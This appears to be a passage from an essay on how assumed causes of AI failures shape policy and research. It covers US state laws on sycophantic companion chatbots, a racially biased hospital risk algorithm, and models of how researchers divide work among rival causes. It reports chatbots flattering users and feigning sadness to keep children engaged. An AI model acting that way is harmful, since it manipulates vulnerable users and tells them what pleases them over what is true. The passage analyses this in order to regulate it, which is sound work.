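In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The attorneys general listed several deaths that reports had linked to chatbots, including the suicides of two teenagers, and warned that the companies might be breaking state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

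In their letter, the attorneys general attribute sycophancy to RLHF, which they write "is known to encourage model outputs that match user beliefs" over truthful ones. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who had blamed human preferences only "in part". The letter's definition of sycophancy, when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", also assumes this cause. That definition fits poorly when a model has picked up flattery from another model's neutral-looking answers, as Olmo 3 did.

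The first of the letter's sixteen demands is that companies train everyone who provides human feedback to recognise sycophancy. This remedy follows from the stated cause, but it does not fit the letter's own example, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Those ratings came from ordinary users, and OpenAI cannot train hundreds of millions of customers. The remedy would also do little for models such as Olmo 3, whose preference data involved no human raters.

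The sixth demand, to separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about safety, implies a commercial cause. Most of the others would make sense whatever had caused the flattery, including tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits, public records of incidents and product recalls. These are familiar tools of consumer protection, a large part of an attorney general's job. The attorneys general's legal powers probably shaped the list more than their theory of RLHF did.

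The letter is therefore strong evidence that the preference explanation reached law enforcement. It is only weak evidence that the explanation changed what officials wanted, because reports of deaths gave them enough reason to act without it.

Later state laws put more emphasis on engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. California's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on children and companion chatbots, traces sycophancy to human feedback during post-training. It also describes research in which users came to trust flattering chatbots more and want to use them again, which rewards companies for leaving the flattery in.

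The bill adopts the second explanation. The June 25, 2026 version defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because of the words "or effect", prosecutors would not have to prove a motive. But the definition would not cover flattery that a model learned from cheerful example answers and that does not make anyone use the model more, even if it led a child to a bad decision.

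The bill required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, which it defined as those likely to substantially impair a user's autonomy. By default, it also limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours per day. Like Stone, the bill distinguished inadvertent from intentional harm, proposing fines of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

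The California Assembly passed SB 1119 on August 31 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). On September 10, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several child-safety bills, which include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). California now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about those risks and undergo an independent audit.

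A Washington state law also treats flattery as a way to keep children using a product. According to the National Law Review, it requires companies to avoid "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as excessive praise.

New York went further with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, which bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery and sycophancy among them. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave, so that they will stay longer (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). In the memo, the cause is thus the pursuit of engagement, but the ban applies to what a chatbot tells a child regardless of the cause. Violations can lead to damages, deletion of data or the shutdown of the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior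 with kids*).

A ban on the behaviour itself does not depend on lawmakers identifying the right cause. That task falls to the developer, which has the best access to the evidence. But such a ban gives the developer no guidance on how to comply, and this particular ban leaves adults unprotected.

Other states have also concentrated on measures that don't depend on a theory of how training causes failures. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All of these laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI and procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

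### Biased data and a badly chosen target

Laws on bias depend more heavily on an assumed cause. A common explanation for why AI systems treat some groups worse is that their training data under-represents those groups. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets data-quality duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring or education. Among other things, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

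The best-known study of bias in medical software, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), found a different cause. It examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score and automatically selected the top 3%. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with their medical records.

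At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. The researchers calculated that their share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been treated alike.

The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the developer had used as a stand-in for need. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it.

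More representative data would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 per illness on one group and $1,600 on another, and the program selects everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. Members of the first group qualify with four illnesses, and members of the second need five. If the developer doubles the number of records from the second group, the program will estimate the $1,600 figure more precisely, but members of that group will still need five illnesses to qualify.

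Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new models on the same patients and changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The program's developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A revised model that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

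Article 10 requires representative data, but an auditor who checked only whether each group was well represented would probably have missed this problem. The article also requires developers to examine their design choices, look for possible biases, and state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent. A developer who took the last requirement seriously would have had to write down the assumption that cost measures need, and someone might have objected.

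"Biased data" is a partly accurate description of this case, since the spending records reflected unequal care. But it suggests that the developer should collect more data, which is expensive and would not have solved the problem. Choosing another target was a better remedy and cost much less. Neither remedy would have removed Black patients' unequal access to doctors, a cause that no software developer could fix.

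### Dividing researchers between rival causes

When researchers are unsure which cause is right, it can be a mistake for all of them to work on the most likely one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained that when each scientist makes the choice that looks best to them, too few people may end up working on the alternatives.

Suppose a failure has one true cause, which is A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. Six teams are looking for a remedy. If n teams work on the true cause, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, as if each had an independent 50% chance. Teams that work on the wrong cause achieve nothing. With a teams on A and b on B, the chance of a remedy is

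0.7 × (1 − 0.5ᵃ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵇ)

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 69% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% |

The sixth team on A adds only about one percentage point to the chance of finding the remedy, because the other five would almost certainly find it if A were the cause. The first team on B adds 15 points. But every team that considers only which cause is more likely will choose A.

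Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives, such as the desire for credit, can improve matters. Suppose the teams working on the true cause share the credit equally if any of them succeeds. When all six work on A, each can expect about 11% of the total credit. A team that moves to B alone can expect 15%, so it has a reason to move. If a second team moved to B, its expected share would fall from about 14% to 11%, so it stays on A. The resulting 5–1 split gives an 83% chance of a remedy, much better than the 69% chance when all six work on A but short of the best possible result.

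Most AI failures have several contributing causes, but much of the arithmetic still applies. If A alone produces 70% of the failures and B alone produces the other 30%, the same formula gives the share that the six teams can expect to eliminate. When a failure needs both causes, however, removing either one prevents it, so the six teams have a 98% chance of success no matter how they divide themselves.

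Putting every team on one cause can also be the right choice. If A is 99% likely, all six teams should work on it. The same is true in the original example if the problem is so hard that each team has only a 5% chance. Six teams on A then succeed 18.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a 5–1 split, because the sixth team still adds almost as much as the first. The argument for spreading out holds only if the favoured cause already has about as many researchers as it can use.

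Kitcher's example also keeps the probabilities fixed, whereas real researchers change their minds as results come in. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Kevin Zollman, 2010) simulates scientists who choose between two methods, one of which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks more promising, then updates their beliefs after seeing some colleagues' results. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky early ones can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake.

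Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right, because some members had not heard the misleading results and kept testing. Stubborn scientists, who began with strong opinions, had a similar effect. But when a group was both poorly connected and stubborn, disagreement lasted so long that it did harm. Zollman concludes that disagreement should last long enough for both options to get a fair test and then end.

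Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They concentrated on stomach acid for about three decades, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the bacterial explanation was largely right.

The benefit of poor communication may be limited. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that it appears only when the two options are hard to tell apart, for example because they differ little or the studies are small. Many questions about AI failures fit that description, since few laboratories can afford to train the same model many times. News of a preprint also reaches most AI researchers within days, which makes the field resemble Zollman's fully connected group. Slowing the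 news down would be unwise, but a funder could pay a few teams to keep testing an unfashionable cause.

### In defence of one cause that can be changed

Someone who wants to prevent a failure needs to know a cause that they can change to make a large difference, so a complete list of causes is not always worth having. In the earlier example of two interacting factors, a developer who knew about only one could still prevent most of the bad answers.

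The developer changed the medical program's target, which removed 84% of the measured disparity even though access to care remained unequal. Waiting for a full explanation of why Black patients receive less care would have delayed this remedy.

A single cause also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. The attorneys general named a training method that the companies chose and control, which made it harder for the companies to blame something else for sycophancy. A list of every possible contributor would have let each company point to a different one.

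This defence works only for a cause that has passed an intervention test. The choice of target in the medical program passed one, as did the choice of preferred and rejected answers in Olmo 3's preference data. No intervention test has yet shown that accuracy-based scoring affects how models are trained, although penalties are easy enough to be worth trying anyway.

People also have to keep measuring the failure itself after they address the cause. Otherwise they may stop at the first cause with a convenient remedy, as the Swedish investigators did. Researchers studying adversarial images made a similar mistake when they concentrated on small changes to pixels.
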